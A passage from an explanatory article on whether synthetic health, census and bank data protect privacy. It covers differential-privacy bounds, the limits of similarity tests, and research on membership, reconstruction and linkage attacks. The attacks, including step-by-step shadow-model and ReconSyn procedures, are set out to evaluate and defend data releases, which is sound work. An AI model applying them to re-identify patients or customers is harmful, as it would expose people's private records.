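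They did better by using a small random batch of private images for the early steps of each output and a model trained on public images for the remaining steps. For 50,000 generated images, ε was at most 11.4. The images scored 27.1 on FID, a measure of distance from real images (lower is better). A diffusion model trained with DP scored 8.4 at an ε of 10. Whether the sampling noise gives any guarantee for an ordinary trained network remains open.

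### Discarding rows that too few people could explain

*Plausible Deniability for Privacy-Preserving Data Synthesis* (Bindschaedler, Shokri and Gunter, 2017) proposed that a hospital could use any generator and check each synthetic row before release. The procedure picks a real row as a seed, keeps some of its values and generates new ones for the rest. It then counts the real rows that could have produced the same synthetic row with about the same probability, and releases the synthetic row only if there are at least k of them.

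If the synthetic row keeps Mrs Jones's rare diagnosis, no other patient could have been its seed, and the test discards it. But a fixed k repeats the problem with deleting rare values. If exactly k patients could have produced a row, removing one of them means that the procedure can never release it. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore add Laplace noise of scale 1/ε₀ to the threshold k. They prove that the procedure then satisfies DP with

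ε = ε₀ + ln(1 + γ/t) and δ = e^(−ε₀(k − t)),

where γ sets how similar the probabilities must be and t is any whole number from 1 to k − 1. With their usual settings of k = 50, γ = 4 and ε₀ = 1, choosing t = 20 gives an ε of 1.18 and a δ of about one in ten trillion.

This guarantee covers one pass through the procedure, which releases at most one row. Under the simple adding rule, 1,000 rows would have a total ε of about 1,180. To bring the total down to 1, the hospital would need thousands of real rows that could have produced each synthetic one, which is impossible with 1,000 patients. The guarantee also protects only the seeds. The generator learns from other people's records, so Bindschaedler and colleagues trained it with DP noise as well.

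Their experiment used about 1.5 million records from the American Community Survey. A model trained on the synthetic rows predicted income correctly 75.3% of the time, compared with 80.4% for one trained on real rows. A large survey with 11 columns is a favourable case, because most people in it have records similar to many others. Unlike the method tested here, commercial filters that delete synthetic rows too close to real ones don't count how many people's records could have produced a row, and they don't randomise the threshold.

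### Hiding the model

A hospital that trains its generator with DP might publish only synthetic rows and keep the model secret. The model's ε also covers the rows, but the rows might reveal less than the model would. Researchers call this effect privacy amplification. It can strengthen an existing guarantee but cannot create one, so it does not help the exact-frequency generator.

Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Amplification Through Synthetic Data*, gave the first formal analysis, for a linear regression model with noise added to its parameters. Each synthetic value comes from feeding d random numbers into the model. When d is large, publishing one value leaks roughly 1/(2d) of what publishing the model would (1/2,000 when d = 1,000), as measured by Rényi divergence, which also underlies zCDP. The advantage shrinks in proportion to the number of values published, and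 the proof no longer holds when more than d values are published. The researchers call the practical impact limited.

*Privacy Amplification Persists under Unlimited Synthetic Data Release* (Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues, 2026) showed that even unlimited synthetic rows don't reveal the exact parameters of a linear generator. The rows reveal the variances of the synthetic columns and the correlations between them, but many different sets of parameters produce the same variances and correlations, so an attacker can't tell which set the generator used.

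When one person's data can change the parameters only slightly, the share of the model's privacy loss that remains is at most

2R² ÷ (2R² + d − 1),

where R is the overall size of the parameters before the noise, in units of the noise added to each one.

| R | d = 11 | d = 101 | d = 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 95% | 67% | 17% |
| 100 | 99.95% | 99.5% | 95% |

The saving is large only when the parameters are small compared with the noise. For the share to fall below one half, R² must be less than (d − 1)/2, while the noise has an expected squared size of at least d. At least two-thirds of the variation in the synthetic rows would then come from the noise rather than the patients. The researchers prove that if nothing limits the size of the parameters, there is no amplification in the worst case. Some training methods impose a limit, but the formula covers only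 linear generators with noise added at the end, and practical generators are neither linear nor trained that way.

Pierquin and colleagues trained 5,000 small neural generators with DP-SGD on two neighbouring datasets and attacked the rows the generators produced. The attack's AUC soon levelled off as the number of rows grew, and it did so at a lower value for generators with more random inputs. These generators could produce only eight different rows, and the researchers present the result as a sign that the theory may generalise, not as a guarantee.

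Amplification also requires that the attacker can't choose the random inputs. The researchers showed in 2025 that an attacker who chooses them can, for some datasets, learn as much from one synthetic value as from the whole model. They were concerned with services that let outsiders query a generator directly. A hospital that offers such a service should rely only on the model's own ε.

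## What attackers recover from synthetic tables

A generator may leak very little in practice even without a useful privacy bound, so researchers test it by attacking it. In the usual attack on individuals, the attacker runs his own copy of the hospital's procedure many times, with and without the target's record, and trains a program to tell the results apart.

### Imitating the hospital's generator

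Suppose an attacker wants to know whether Mrs Jones's record was among the 1,000 used to train a hospital's generator. He has her record, the published table of 1,000 synthetic patients, the software the hospital used, and 10,000 records of similar patients from another source, such as a different hospital. He can run a shadow-model attack as follows.

1. He draws 1,000 records at random from his 10,000 and fits a generator to them. This generator is a shadow model, a stand-in for the hospital's.
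2. He samples several synthetic tables from it and labels them "without".
3. He adds Mrs Jones's record to the same 1,000, fits another generator, samples from it and labels those tables "with".
4. He repeats this with fresh draws until he has labelled tables from a number of shadow models.
5. He reduces each table to a short list of numbers, called features, such as the average of each column.
6. He trains a classifier, a program that predicts a label, on these lists.
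7. He calculates the same features for the hospital's table and takes the classifier's answer as his guess.

An attack can fail on a synthetic table that leaks information if it uses the wrong features, meaning the summaries the attacker computes from the table. A table with 1,000 rows and 20 columns holds 20,000 values, and most of them vary by chance from one table to the next. If Mrs Jones had an enormous hospital bill, including her in the original data may raise the average bill in the synthetic table, which a few column summaries would pick up. If only the combination of her age and illness is unusual, the attacker needs features that capture how columns vary together.

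### The linkability game

Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data*, built a game around this attack to measure how much a person gains when a hospital publishes a synthetic table instead of the real one. The attacker picks a target. A referee draws 999 random records and tosses a coin, which decides whether to add the target or another random person. The referee fits a generator to the 1,000 records and gives the attacker one synthetic table, and the attacker guesses how the coin fell. Over many rounds,

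privacy gain = 1 − (true positive rate − false positive rate).

Here the two rates are calculated over tables made with and without the target, rather than over individual records. Someone with the real table could look the target up, so a gain of 0 means that the synthetic table protects the target no better than the real one. A gain of 1 means that the attacker does no better than random guessing.

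They tested five generators. Three had no formal protection: one that samples each column independently from its frequencies, a Bayesian network, and CTGAN. The other two, PrivBayes (a Bayesian network) and PATE-GAN, were designed to satisfy differential privacy (DP). The data were Texas hospital records and a standard census table called Adult. The attacker had 10,000 reference records and ten shadow models, and saw only one synthetic table. For each dataset, they attacked five randomly chosen people and five hand-picked outliers, such as patients with very high charges.

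Without DP, the randomly chosen people were almost perfectly protected, with gains close to 1, but the outliers were not. In the Texas data, one outlier had a gain below 0.005 when the hospital used CTGAN, so the attacker recognised more than 99.5% of the tables made with that patient and misjudged fewer than 0.5% of the others. Three of the five outliers had gains below 0.3 with CTGAN. A gain of 0.3 is harder to interpret because it could mean a true positive rate of 70% with no false positives, or 85% with a false positive rate of 15%. Because the outliers were picked by hand, the experiment doesn't show how many of the 1,000 patients were this exposed.

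The researchers also found that nobody could predict who would be exposed. For the independent-column generator on the Adult data, the lowest gain was 0.64 when the attacker used simple column summaries, but below 0.32 when the attacker used correlations between columns. The most vulnerable person also changed. Although that generator doesn't model correlations, some of them still appeared in its output.

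The paper then compared synthetic data with an older approach, which groups categories, removes rows with rare values, caps high numbers and makes each patient's demographic details match those of at least nine others. The older approach protected two of the Texas outliers well, with gains of at least 0.8, but left three with gains of 0.3 or less against some attack. Under the attack based on column summaries, the Bayesian network raised the gains for those three to at least 0.48, though one of the other outliers was worse off. On privacy alone, synthetic data therefore did better for most of the outliers. The paper's conclusion that synthetic data offers no better trade-off also depends on how much accuracy is lost.

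Surprisingly, the DP software did not always protect outliers as much as it should have. With ε set to 0.1, any attacker's advantage, meaning the gap between the two rates, should be at most e^0.1 − 1, or about 0.11, so the gain should be at least 0.89. Two of the Texas outliers had gains below 0.1. Stadler and colleagues traced the problem to how the software read the range of each numerical column and the list of possible categories directly from the private data. An outlier could stretch the range or add a category, and the noise did not hide this. When they supplied the ranges and categories from outside the data, most of the gains rose above 0.89.

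### The dispute over missing outliers

Sarmin, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) replied in *Synthetic Data* that the game had made the attacker's job too easy. Its random samples of 1,000 Texas patients happened to contain nobody with charges like the target's, so a table contained an extreme patient only when it was made with the target. The classifier therefore had only to detect that a table contained an extreme patient, without recognizing that patient as the target.

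To demonstrate this, they changed the test so that the tables made without the target always included a different outlier with similar values. The attacker often mistook this outlier for the target, so false positives rose and the privacy gain increased substantially. They argue that other unusual people in real data also make the target harder to detect.

If an attacker doesn't know who else is in the data, signs of a patient with a $2 million bill show only that the hospital had such a patient. But the revised test goes too far by guaranteeing a lookalike every time. If one patient in 5,000 has comparable charges, a random sample of 1,000 would include at least one about 18% of the time. In the other 82%, the target would have no lookalike. The revised test also didn't train the attacker on tables that contained a lookalike instead of the target. With that training, an attacker might learn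 to tell the two apart.

Sarmin and colleagues also used the missing outliers to explain the apparent breach of DP. Stadler and colleagues used a bound from a theorem whose proof, according to Sarmin and colleagues, requires both datasets to have identical distributions. Datasets with and without an extreme patient don't meet that requirement.

That explanation fails because the DP guarantee covers every pair of datasets that differ in one person's data, however extreme that person is. Sarmin and colleagues' own definition has no condition about distributions. The limit on an attacker's true positive rate therefore applies to each set of 999 other patients, and averaging over many such sets keeps the advantage within e^ε − 1 when δ is negligible. The game replaces one person with another, which might double ε to 0.2, but the gain should still be at least 0.78. When δ is negligible, an advantage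 of 0.9 is possible only if the real ε is at least ln 19 (about 2.9).

The repair supports the same conclusion. Stadler and colleagues changed how the software obtained ranges and categories but left the sampling alone, and most of the violations disappeared. Some gains stayed below the bound, and they could not fully explain why. One possible reason is that they still derived the ranges for the Adult data from the dataset itself, though they widened them.

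Sarmin and colleagues make a stronger case about the comparison with older methods. Stadler and colleagues capped extreme values before applying the older approach but not before fitting the generators. When Sarmin and colleagues capped them before both, synthetic data offered a better balance of privacy and accuracy than the older approach. Capping also removes much of what made the outliers easy to find, so their result applies to hospitals that cap extreme values, not to generation alone.

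### Why rare people stand out

Rarity matters because adding one person changes a table of averages and frequencies, and an attacker can notice the change only if it is large compared with chance variation.

Suppose hospital bills average $40,000 with a standard deviation of $50,000. The average of 1,000 real bills varies by about $1,600 from sample to sample. Sampling 1,000 synthetic bills adds a similar amount of variation, and together they make the averages of synthetic tables vary by about $2,200. Replacing an average patient with one whose bill is $60,000 moves the average by $20, too little to detect. Replacing the same patient with one whose bill is $5 million moves it by almost $5,000, more than twice the chance variation. Other patients with bills in the millions would hide that patient, which is why the lookalikes in the revised test made a difference.

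Some generators add to the problem. CTGAN trains more often on rows with rare categories, because it would otherwise reproduce them poorly. The only patient with a certain diagnosis therefore influences the network far more than a patient with a common diagnosis.

### Recovering a hidden column

Other attacks don't depend on rarity. Linear reconstruction targets everyone in the table at once, and it recovers a hidden value instead of membership. Imagine that an attacker knows the sex, postcode and age of three patients, Ann, Bea and Carl, and wants to know which of them have diabetes. Ann and Bea are women, Bea and Carl share a postcode, and Ann and Carl are over 70. The synthetic table, scaled to the size of the real one, suggests 1.2 diabetic women, 1.7 diabetic people in that postcode and 0.9 diabetic people over 70. If a, b and c are 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 for a patient without,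 then

a + b = 1.2, b + c = 1.7 and a + c = 0.9.

The solution is a = 0.2, b = 1.0 and c = 0.7. Rounding to whole numbers, the attacker concludes that Bea and Carl have diabetes and Ann doesn't.

With 1,000 patients there are 1,000 unknowns, but a table with 20 columns has 1,140 sets of three columns, each with many combinations of values to count. The attacker looks for the values between 0 and 1 that fit all these counts with the smallest total error, which ordinary software can do quickly. Each count is only slightly wrong, and a common patient contributes to as many of them as a rare one.

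In 2024 Annamalai, Gadotti and Rocher applied this idea to several kinds of generator, including graphical models, GANs and generators with DP. Their attacker tried to infer one column and knew the others for the people in the data. They designed their test to distinguish leaked information from facts about the population, and found that the attack could be highly accurate even for arbitrary records. A generator with DP performed best, but it combined protection with reasonable accuracy only in very specific settings.

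They also found that publishing more synthetic rows made the attack far more effective. If 5% of patients are diabetic women, sampling typically shifts their count in a synthetic table of 1,000 rows by about 7. With 100,000 rows, the count scaled back to 1,000 patients varies by about 0.7, which is small enough for one patient to make a noticeable difference. The attacker still sees only what the generator preserved, because publishing more rows doesn't remove any difference between the generator's frequencies and the real ones.

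### A contest against diffusion models

In 2025 the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, ran MIDST, a contest in which outsiders attacked diffusion models that generate tables. *Privacy Potions for Production*, a white paper the institute wrote with several companies, describes the contest. The organisers trained 20 models on transactions from a Czech bank. For each model they gave contestants 200 records, half of them from the training data, and asked them to identify that half. In three months 71 participants submitted more than 700 attacks.

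The organisers scored attacks by the share of training records found at a false positive rate of 10%, where guessing would find 10%. The best attack on single tables found 46% with access to the models' parameters and 25% with only the synthetic output. The organisers call the output-only setting black-box, but it corresponds to what Cormode and colleagues call no-box. The records came from the whole table rather than a selection of outliers, so the leakage affected a sizeable share of ordinary records.

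The institute then varied the models and repeated the winning attack. Larger training sets reduced leakage and improved the synthetic data. Larger models leaked more without producing better data. Generating ten rows for every training record instead of one also made the attack more successful, especially when the training set was small.

A false positive rate of 10% allows the attacker many wrong guesses. With the same proportions as in the clinic example, 1,000 customers in the training data and 100,000 other people, only about 4% of the stronger attack's flags would be correct. For the attack that sees only the output, the figure would be about 2%, compared with 1% for picking names at random. The contest shows that these models leak information about many records, but not that a stranger could confidently pick out customers.

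### Blends of real people

Some popular methods pick a real patient as a seed, find that patient's nearest neighbours and blend their values into a new row, without fitting a model to the whole population. SMOTE, described earlier, is one of them. Avatar, a commercial product that hospitals and government agencies use, first compresses the columns into a smaller number of combined ones and then takes a randomly weighted average of the seed's k nearest neighbours. Simulant takes each value from one of the neighbours and multiplies it by a random number close to 1.

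*Neighborhood Watch* (Lautraite, Allard and colleagues, August 2026) tested a membership attack on tables made with SMOTE, Avatar and Simulant. The attack used 50 shadow models and combined the scores of several existing attacks. The attacker knew the method, its settings and the candidates' full records. At a false positive rate of 10% and k = 10, the attack found very roughly 50% to 70% of the members for SMOTE and Avatar, and about 20% for Simulant on the two medical datasets.

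For a linkage attack, the team ran each method 200 times to see where the rows made from each seed usually fall, then assigned each published row to the seed most likely to have produced it. For Avatar with k = 10, this worked better than choosing the nearest real row.

| Dataset | Guessing | Nearest real row | Nearest in compressed columns | New attack | New attack, most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
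| Breast tumours, 449 people | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 10.2% | 8.8% |
| HIV patients, 2,139 people | 0.05% | 4.2% | 4.9% | 29.2% | 54.5% |
| California housing, 20,640 rows | 0.005% | 6.4% | 18.0% | 21.5% | 35.5% |

The attacker in this test holds the entire original dataset, which Lautraite and colleagues concede is unrealistic. Someone who already has all the real rows learns nothing about a patient by finding which one produced a synthetic row. The test matters more for the legal question of whether a synthetic row still relates to an identifiable person, which for Avatar it often does.

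Their reconstruction attack needs much less. When k = 2, each avatar lies on a line between two real patients, and a real patient who contributed to several avatars lies where several lines meet. Suppose three avatars have ages and blood pressures of (52, 124), (54, 128) and (58, 136), and three others have (46, 124), (44, 126) and (41, 129). The lines through the two groups cross at (50, 120), which is a real patient. With only two columns, any two lines are likely to cross, but with 20 columns two unrelated lines almost never meet, so a crossing is strong evidence of a real patient.

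An earlier attack on SMOTE used the same geometry and recovered on average 85% of the real rows in eight datasets, with no false ones. It relied on SMOTE reusing each real row several times. Lautraite and colleagues extended it to tables in which each patient is used as a seed only once. They report that it reconstructs a significant part of the breast tumour data, though they expect some false reconstructions. The paper that introduced Avatar had claimed "no risk of reidentification". The extended attack needs only the published table and the knowledge that k = 2. Two releases of data on people with multiple sclerosis used that setting, and one of them included placebo patients from a clinical trial.

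Simulant's makers say that its random multiplication provides differential privacy, but Lautraite and colleagues dispute this. One flaw is that multiplying zero by any number gives zero, so a patient's value of zero stays unchanged.

Genetic data raises a similar problem. *HAPNEST* generates artificial genomes and traits in bulk, mainly by joining stretches copied from real reference genomes. A long or rare stretch might point to a particular reference person, and *PRISM-G*, a proposed privacy score for synthetic genomes, warns that a genome can identify its owner even without a name attached. Reem Al-Saidi tested HAPNEST on data from CanPath, a large Canadian health cohort (Schaessens Coleman, 2026, *Synthetic Doesn’t Mean Private*). *How Do We Know Synthetic Data Is Protecting Privacy?* (Marra, 2026) draws the lesson from her work that privacy has to be proven rather than assumed.

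### Studies that found little

Several teams have attacked synthetic tables and recovered almost nothing. *An integrated evaluation framework for synthetic clinical data in severely imbalanced settings* reports a shadow-model attack on data about four diseases, generated with CTGAN and another neural network. The attack's AUC was between 0.496 and 0.502. At a false positive rate of 5%, it found 4.6% to 5.2% of members, about what guessing would achieve.

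*An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) describes a test on a generator trained on 9,000 records. The attacker had a large advantage because he knew the true status of several hundred people and could train his attack on them. The attack's average AUC on other people was 0.498. Another attack reached 0.548 in one of 20 random splits of the test data but averaged 0.49 over all of them, so reporting only the best run would have wrongly suggested leakage.

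These results are compatible with the attacks on outliers. An attack that identified 1% of members with certainty and guessed about the rest, similar to one Carlini and colleagues imagined, would have an AUC of only 0.505. In the 9,000-record study, the AUC typically varied by 0.029 between divisions, so 90 fully exposed people could have gone unnoticed. The clinical study is more informative, because the same 1% would have raised its true positive rate at 5% false positives to about 6%, above the reported range. It is good evidence that this attack did not expose even 1% of the patients. A different attack might do better, because Lautraite and colleagues found that no existing attack was best across all their datasets and methods.

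In *Evaluating Identity Disclosure Risk in Fully Synthetic Health Data*, El Emam measured a different risk, that an attacker matches a synthetic row to a real person and learns something new about them. The risks for two synthetic datasets were 0.0198 and 0.0086, well below a common threshold of 0.09. They were four and five times lower, respectively, than the risks for the original datasets, which were therefore about 0.08 and 0.04. Since the original data would also have passed the threshold, the reductions are a better argument for synthetic data than passing the threshold is.

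### Whether the attackers know too much

The Vector Institute gave the winning MIDST attack worse information to test part of a common objection from defenders of synthetic data, that these attackers have more help than any real one would. In one test the attacker's data came from entirely different bank accounts, and in another from a later period. In a third, random values replaced half of the features in his data. In the last, he knew how the values in each column were distributed but nothing about how the columns related. None of these changes affected his success much when he saw only the synthetic output. When he had the model's parameters, his success fell from 46% to 41% at worst.

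He also didn't need much computing power, since a handful of shadow models worked about as well as many. Not knowing the generator's settings hurt him more, and his success dropped significantly if his shadow models used far fewer diffusion or training steps than the bank's model. Keeping the settings secret may therefore give some protection, but only until someone leaks them or guesses them closely.

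The objection is stronger against the assumption that the attacker has the target's complete record. Someone who has a list of a person's bank transactions probably knows which bank the person uses, so confirming membership would tell him little. Linear reconstruction avoids this problem because the attacker doesn't already have the value he wants, though he needs the other columns for many people at once. Pilgram and colleagues warned that assuming a complete record can also understate the danger.

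Testing with equal numbers of members and non-members also helps the attacker. Real attackers usually face many more non-members, as in the bank example. This imbalance matters most for attacks that do only slightly better than guessing on everyone, and much less for someone like the Texas outlier whose gain was below 0.005. If an attacker thought there was a 1% chance that this patient was in the data, and his false positive rate was 0.5%, a positive result would raise that chance to about 67%. This figure assumes that no other patient at the hospital resembles the outlier, which an attacker can judge only if he knows the population well.

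In other respects, the tests give attackers less than they could have in practice. Stadler and colleagues limited their attackers to one table of 1,000 rows and three simple sets of features, while customers of some commercial services can generate as many rows as they like. Some attackers can also exploit the privacy scores that vendors publish with their data.

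## Whether passing a similarity test shows that little has leaked

A vendor could accept that every attack described so far works and still argue that its similarity tests would have rejected the tables that leaked. *The DCR Delusion* checked this by running the tests and the attacks on the same synthetic tables.

### Tables that pass and still leak

The researchers combined three older generators with three public datasets and produced more than 10,000 synthetic tables across the nine setups. The generators were a model that samples each column independently, a Bayesian network and CTGAN. The datasets came from the US census, the UK census and a Portuguese bank. In each setup, the researchers picked the 100 people whose records looked most exposed and attacked each of them with 1,000 shadow models.

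A table counted as private only if it passed all three usual tests, which measure identical matches, distance to closest record (DCR) and nearest neighbour distance ratio. Every table passed in seven of the nine setups. In the other two, which both used the Bayesian network, 12% of the tables failed on the UK census and 0.4% on the bank data. Yet in most setups the attack reached an AUC of at least 0.6 for a sizeable share of the targets, and at least 0.8 for some. On the UK census, the attack worked as well against the tables that passed as against all the tables.

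The most exposed person, with an AUC of 0.94, was the only one in the US census data whose native country was "Holland-Netherlands". That value appeared in 92% of the synthetic tables when CTGAN's training data included this record, and in none when it didn't. The similarity tests missed this because of differences in the other 14 columns.

Since the targets were unusual people, the researchers also attacked all 1,000 people in one setup, the Bayesian network on the US census. The AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 of them and at least 0.8 for 54. Chance can't explain these scores, since it would rarely move the AUC more than 0.04 from 0.5 with 1,000 trial tables per person. Every table in this setup passed the similarity test, whether the test used the 5th percentile of the distances or any other percentile up to the 10th. This is one generator on one small dataset, but it shows that tables can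 pass the test and still leak information about a fifth of the people.

Diffusion models gave a similar result. The researchers trained ten TabDDPM and ten ClavaDDPM models, and all 20 synthetic tables passed the DCR test. They then ran the winning attacks from the MIDST contest, with the threshold set so high that the attack flagged none of 200 non-members. The version that uses only synthetic output still found more than 5% of the members for most tables and over 10% for some. The version that uses the model's parameters found more than 20% for every TabDDPM table and for most of the ClavaDDPM ones. Even with no false positives among 200 non-members, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 1.5%, so an attacker testing everyone in a town could still wrongly identify some people as members.

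Some researchers also claim that a generator with a larger average distance is more private. If that were right, attacks should succeed less often where the distance is larger. For the diffusion models, the correlation between distance and the success of the output-only attack was 0.47 for TabDDPM and 0.10 for ClavaDDPM, which is the wrong direction if anything. For the attack that used the model's parameters, it was 0.11 and −0.03. But these figures come from only ten tables each, and a correlation between ten pairs of numbers has to exceed about 0.63 before it is unlikely to be due to chance. The ten tables also came from the same kind of generator, so they probably differed little in how much they leaked. The experiment shows that average distance can't rank similar tables, but it doesn't test whether it can distinguish a generator that copies from one that doesn't.

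Researchers still rely on these measures. *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025) presents a generator that learns from as few as 30 records, and concludes that no individual record leaked because a histogram of distances has no spike near zero. A distance test deserves the least trust with so few people, because almost everyone is unusual and each person has a large influence on the model. *Copula-Based Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) treats a generator as sufficiently private if its DCR score is above 0.1, on a scale where 0 means minimal privacy and 1 means that the synthetic rows are as far from the real ones as random rows are. It acknowledges that this threshold may be arbitrary and proposes a different test alongside it.

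### Why a pass can mean so little

Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023) built tables that pass all three tests but plainly expose real people. In the simplest case, a hospital publishes its holdout set as synthetic data. The table passes because its distances to the training rows are identical to the holdout set's, but half of the patients' real records are now public. No generator would do this by itself, because it never sees the holdout set. The example shows only that the tests can't detect harm to people outside the training data.

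Another of their examples is closer to what could go wrong in practice. Suppose 50 of a hospital's 1,000 training patients are unusual. The hospital publishes all 50 records with tiny changes, plus 5,000 copies of one ordinary row that isn't especially close to any patient. The near-copies have the 50 smallest distances, but the 5th percentile is about the 250th smallest of 5,050, so it falls on a copy of the ordinary row and the table passes the distance test. The table also passes the matching test, since no row is an exact copy of a patient's record.

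They also tested the filters that some vendors use to delete synthetic rows too close to real ones. They drew 100,000 fresh datasets from the formula that had produced their training data, without fitting any model, so the unfiltered datasets would have revealed nothing about the training records. After they applied such a filter, a plot of the remaining points showed a visible hole around every training outlier, a pattern they call "Swiss cheese".

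### How the scores leak

Customers who see the exact test scores for a synthetic table can often also change the table, for example by generating extra rows of a certain kind. Ganev and De Cristofaro's DifferenceAttack exploits this. Suppose an attacker knows Mrs Jones's full medical record. He asks for the scores of a synthetic table and learns that three of its rows match training rows. He then adds a row identical to her record and asks again. If the number of matches rises to four, her record was in the training data, unless another patient has an identical one. If he knows everything except her diagnosis, he can try each possible diagnosis and see which one raises the count.

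DifferenceAttack was right every time against one target and five generators, and it took less than a second. Three established membership attacks on the same target mostly had AUCs below 0.66, and some took more than 120 hours.

The same paper's ReconSyn attack doesn't need to know anyone's record in advance. It works roughly as follows.

1. The attacker generates many synthetic rows, groups similar ones, and keeps the small isolated groups, because unusual patients are likely to be there.
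2. He finds out how far each of these rows is from the nearest real patient. The scores describe whole tables, so he submits one row together with 100 copies of a common row whose distance he already knows, and calculates the distance of the new row from the result. If the distance is 0, the row is a real patient's record.
3. He corrects the near misses. Suppose a row matches a real patient in 19 of 20 columns, so that its distance is 1. He changes one column at a time. Changing a correct column raises the distance to 2, while changing the wrong one doesn't raise it. Once he knows which column is wrong, he tries its possible values until the distance falls to 0.

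ReconSyn recovered between 78% and 100% of the outliers in the training data, depending on the generator and dataset, and every row it reported was real. On the full US census data, the first two steps found at most 5% of the outliers for four of the five generators. The corrections raised this to between 78% and 90%. The attack used up to 5,000 queries, and each phase took less than a day on one rented server.

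Most of this leakage came from the scores, not the generators. Ganev and De Cristofaro also attacked two very crude generators, one of which picks each value at random from those in its column. On a cut-down version of the census data, they still recovered about 79% of all the training rows. The attack's success depends heavily on the number of queries. With a single table and a single set of scores, they recovered 8% to 17% of the outliers in the cut-down data, and at most a third of their guesses were right. On the larger datasets, they recovered none.

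Using differential privacy (DP) in the generator doesn't stop the scores from leaking records. ReconSyn still recovered more than 95% of the outliers in the cut-down data when the generator's ε was 0.1 or 1. That ε doesn't cover the scores, because they are calculated exactly from the real data, without added noise. Whether Mrs Jones's record is in the data can change the number of matches with certainty, just as it can change an exact count of patients with diabetes. The scores therefore satisfy DP only if δ is 1, which gives no protection. The synthetic table alone keeps its DP guarantee, but the table and its scores together have none.

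### What defenders of the tests reply

Ganev and De Cristofaro object that if a vendor hid the scores, customers would have to take its word that a table had passed. They add that even a "pass" or "fail" alone could in principle help an attacker find rows at least 95% similar to real ones. Adding DP noise to the scores would use up some ε for every table, so the vendor could no longer offer unlimited generation. The vendor could limit the number of queries, but its software often runs on the customer's own computers, where the vendor can't count them.

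Most of these objections concern how vendors sell their products. Ganev and De Cristofaro contacted two companies before publication. In response, one stopped offering filters alongside DP training and the other changed its marketing materials. A hospital that runs the tests itself, publishes one table and keeps the scores private faces little risk from ReconSyn. But keeping the scores private doesn't protect the 200 people in the census experiment, because that attack never used the scores.

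Defenders also say that the tests catch serious copying, and the evidence supports this claim. In experiments by Plasencia Palacios and colleagues, the DCR score still responded to overtraining after they removed up to 10% of the outliers from the training data. On the Texas hospital records, most simulated attacks had little success once the outliers were gone. So a failed test is a good reason not to publish a table.

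In *ReMIA*, Scassola, Coser and Saccani (2026), also from Aindo, ran several tests on 33 combinations of dataset and generator. A distance test flagged 3 of the 33. A shadow-model attack on the single most unusual record flagged 19 of the 21 combinations on which it was feasible to run. They conclude that distance to closest record (DCR) is not a reliable indicator of privacy risk, although Saccani also co-wrote the defence of distance measures.

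One of the generators with a high distance score was a Bayesian network trained on 1,000 US census records. In *The DCR Delusion*, every table from this kind of setup had passed. *The DCR Delusion* measured the distance from each synthetic row to the nearest training row and looked at the 5th percentile, whereas Scassola and colleagues measured from real records to the nearest synthetic row and found that training records were closer than holdout records in 76% of comparisons. So some failures of similarity tests come from a poor choice of rule, but the better rule still missed most of the leakage that the other attacks found.

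Stronger tests take longer to run. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) gives the example of a company that publishes synthetic versions of billions of records every week. Training many extra generators before each release would cause delays that make the data less valuable. In Scassola and colleagues' experiments, a shadow-model attack on one person required training the generator 1,200 times.

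The paper's own test, ReMIA, trains the generator only twice. The hospital makes two training sets that contain different patients, though they may share some, and generates a synthetic table from each. It trains a classifier to tell the two synthetic tables apart, then uses the classifier to predict which training set each real patient came from. If the generator learned only general patterns, the classifier can't do better than guessing. ReMIA flagged 24 of the 33 combinations. Its scores tended to rise and fall with those of a shadow-model attack on a typical record (rank correlation 0.64), but were almost unrelated to those of the attack on the most unusual record (0.17). ReMIA therefore takes little compute to check how exposed ordinary patients are, but the hospital needs another way to check the outliers.

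### A test with a control group

*Phantoms and Disclosures* (Amin, Das and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for synthetic text, where distances between records are harder to define. Like the similarity tests, it uses a holdout set, but it looks for specific details that reappear in the synthetic data. The auditor also needs the original records and the synthetic output, but not planted records, extra training runs or access to the model.

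The auditor tosses a coin to assign each person's records to the training set or the holdout set, then searches the synthetic text for details that only one person in the original data has, such as a phone number, an account number or a long sequence of words. If a detail matches someone in the holdout set, it can't have come from that person's records, because the generator wasn't trained on them. Amin and colleagues call these matches phantom disclosures. They can occur because phone numbers follow predictable patterns, or because the language model had already been trained on web text containing the person's details.

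In one experiment, a small language model trained on financial documents containing invented personal details generated 100,000 texts. The texts contained 763 personal details that each belonged to only one person, 492 from the training set and 271 from the holdout set. Without the holdout set, the auditor might have counted all 492 as leaks. But because a coin toss had made the two groups alike, about 271 of the 492 would probably have appeared anyway, leaving about 221 that appeared because of the training.

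If the generator had learned nothing about individuals, each match would be equally likely to come from either group. Under DP with δ = 0, the training set's expected share of the matches is at most

e^ε / (1 + e^ε),

the same formula that limits an attacker's accuracy when he starts from even odds. The observed share was 64%. After allowing for luck, and for the fact that one person can account for several matches, the auditors were 95% confident that the underlying share was at least 59%. That requires an ε of at least ln(0.59/0.41), or about 0.36. A version of the test that counts people instead of details, and looks for long word sequences, raised the minimum to 3.24.

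The hospital can also see which details reappeared and judge how harmful they are or remove them, which a distance percentile doesn't allow. But the statistical part of the test can't detect a leak that affects only one or two people. If four people's details appear and each person was equally likely to be in or out of the training set, all four would be in it by chance one time in 16. With five people, the probability is one in 32, which is below the usual 5% threshold.

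### What an attack can prove and what it can't

Every attack of this kind gives a lower bound on leakage. The DP limit on an attacker's true positive rate also works in reverse, so any attack that someone has carried out shows that

ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ) ÷ false positive rate).

If an attack finds 20% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, ε must be at least ln 20, or about 3, assuming δ is negligible. If it finds only 1% of members at that rate, the lower bound on ε is 0, which holds for every procedure. This result doesn't show that ε is small, because a different attack on the same table might find 20%.

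Results from Amin and colleagues illustrate how much the choice of attack matters. They asked a commercial language model to rewrite each document without copying sentences or including personal details, then tested the rewritten texts in three ways. The table gives the smallest ε consistent with each test's result.

| Original texts | Personal details | Long word sequences | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
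| Financial documents | 0 | 2.04 | 0.25 |
| *New York Times* comments | 0 | 0.65 | 5.28 |
| Panorama (invented personal details) | 1.65 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Tweets | 0 | 1.29 | 5.01 |

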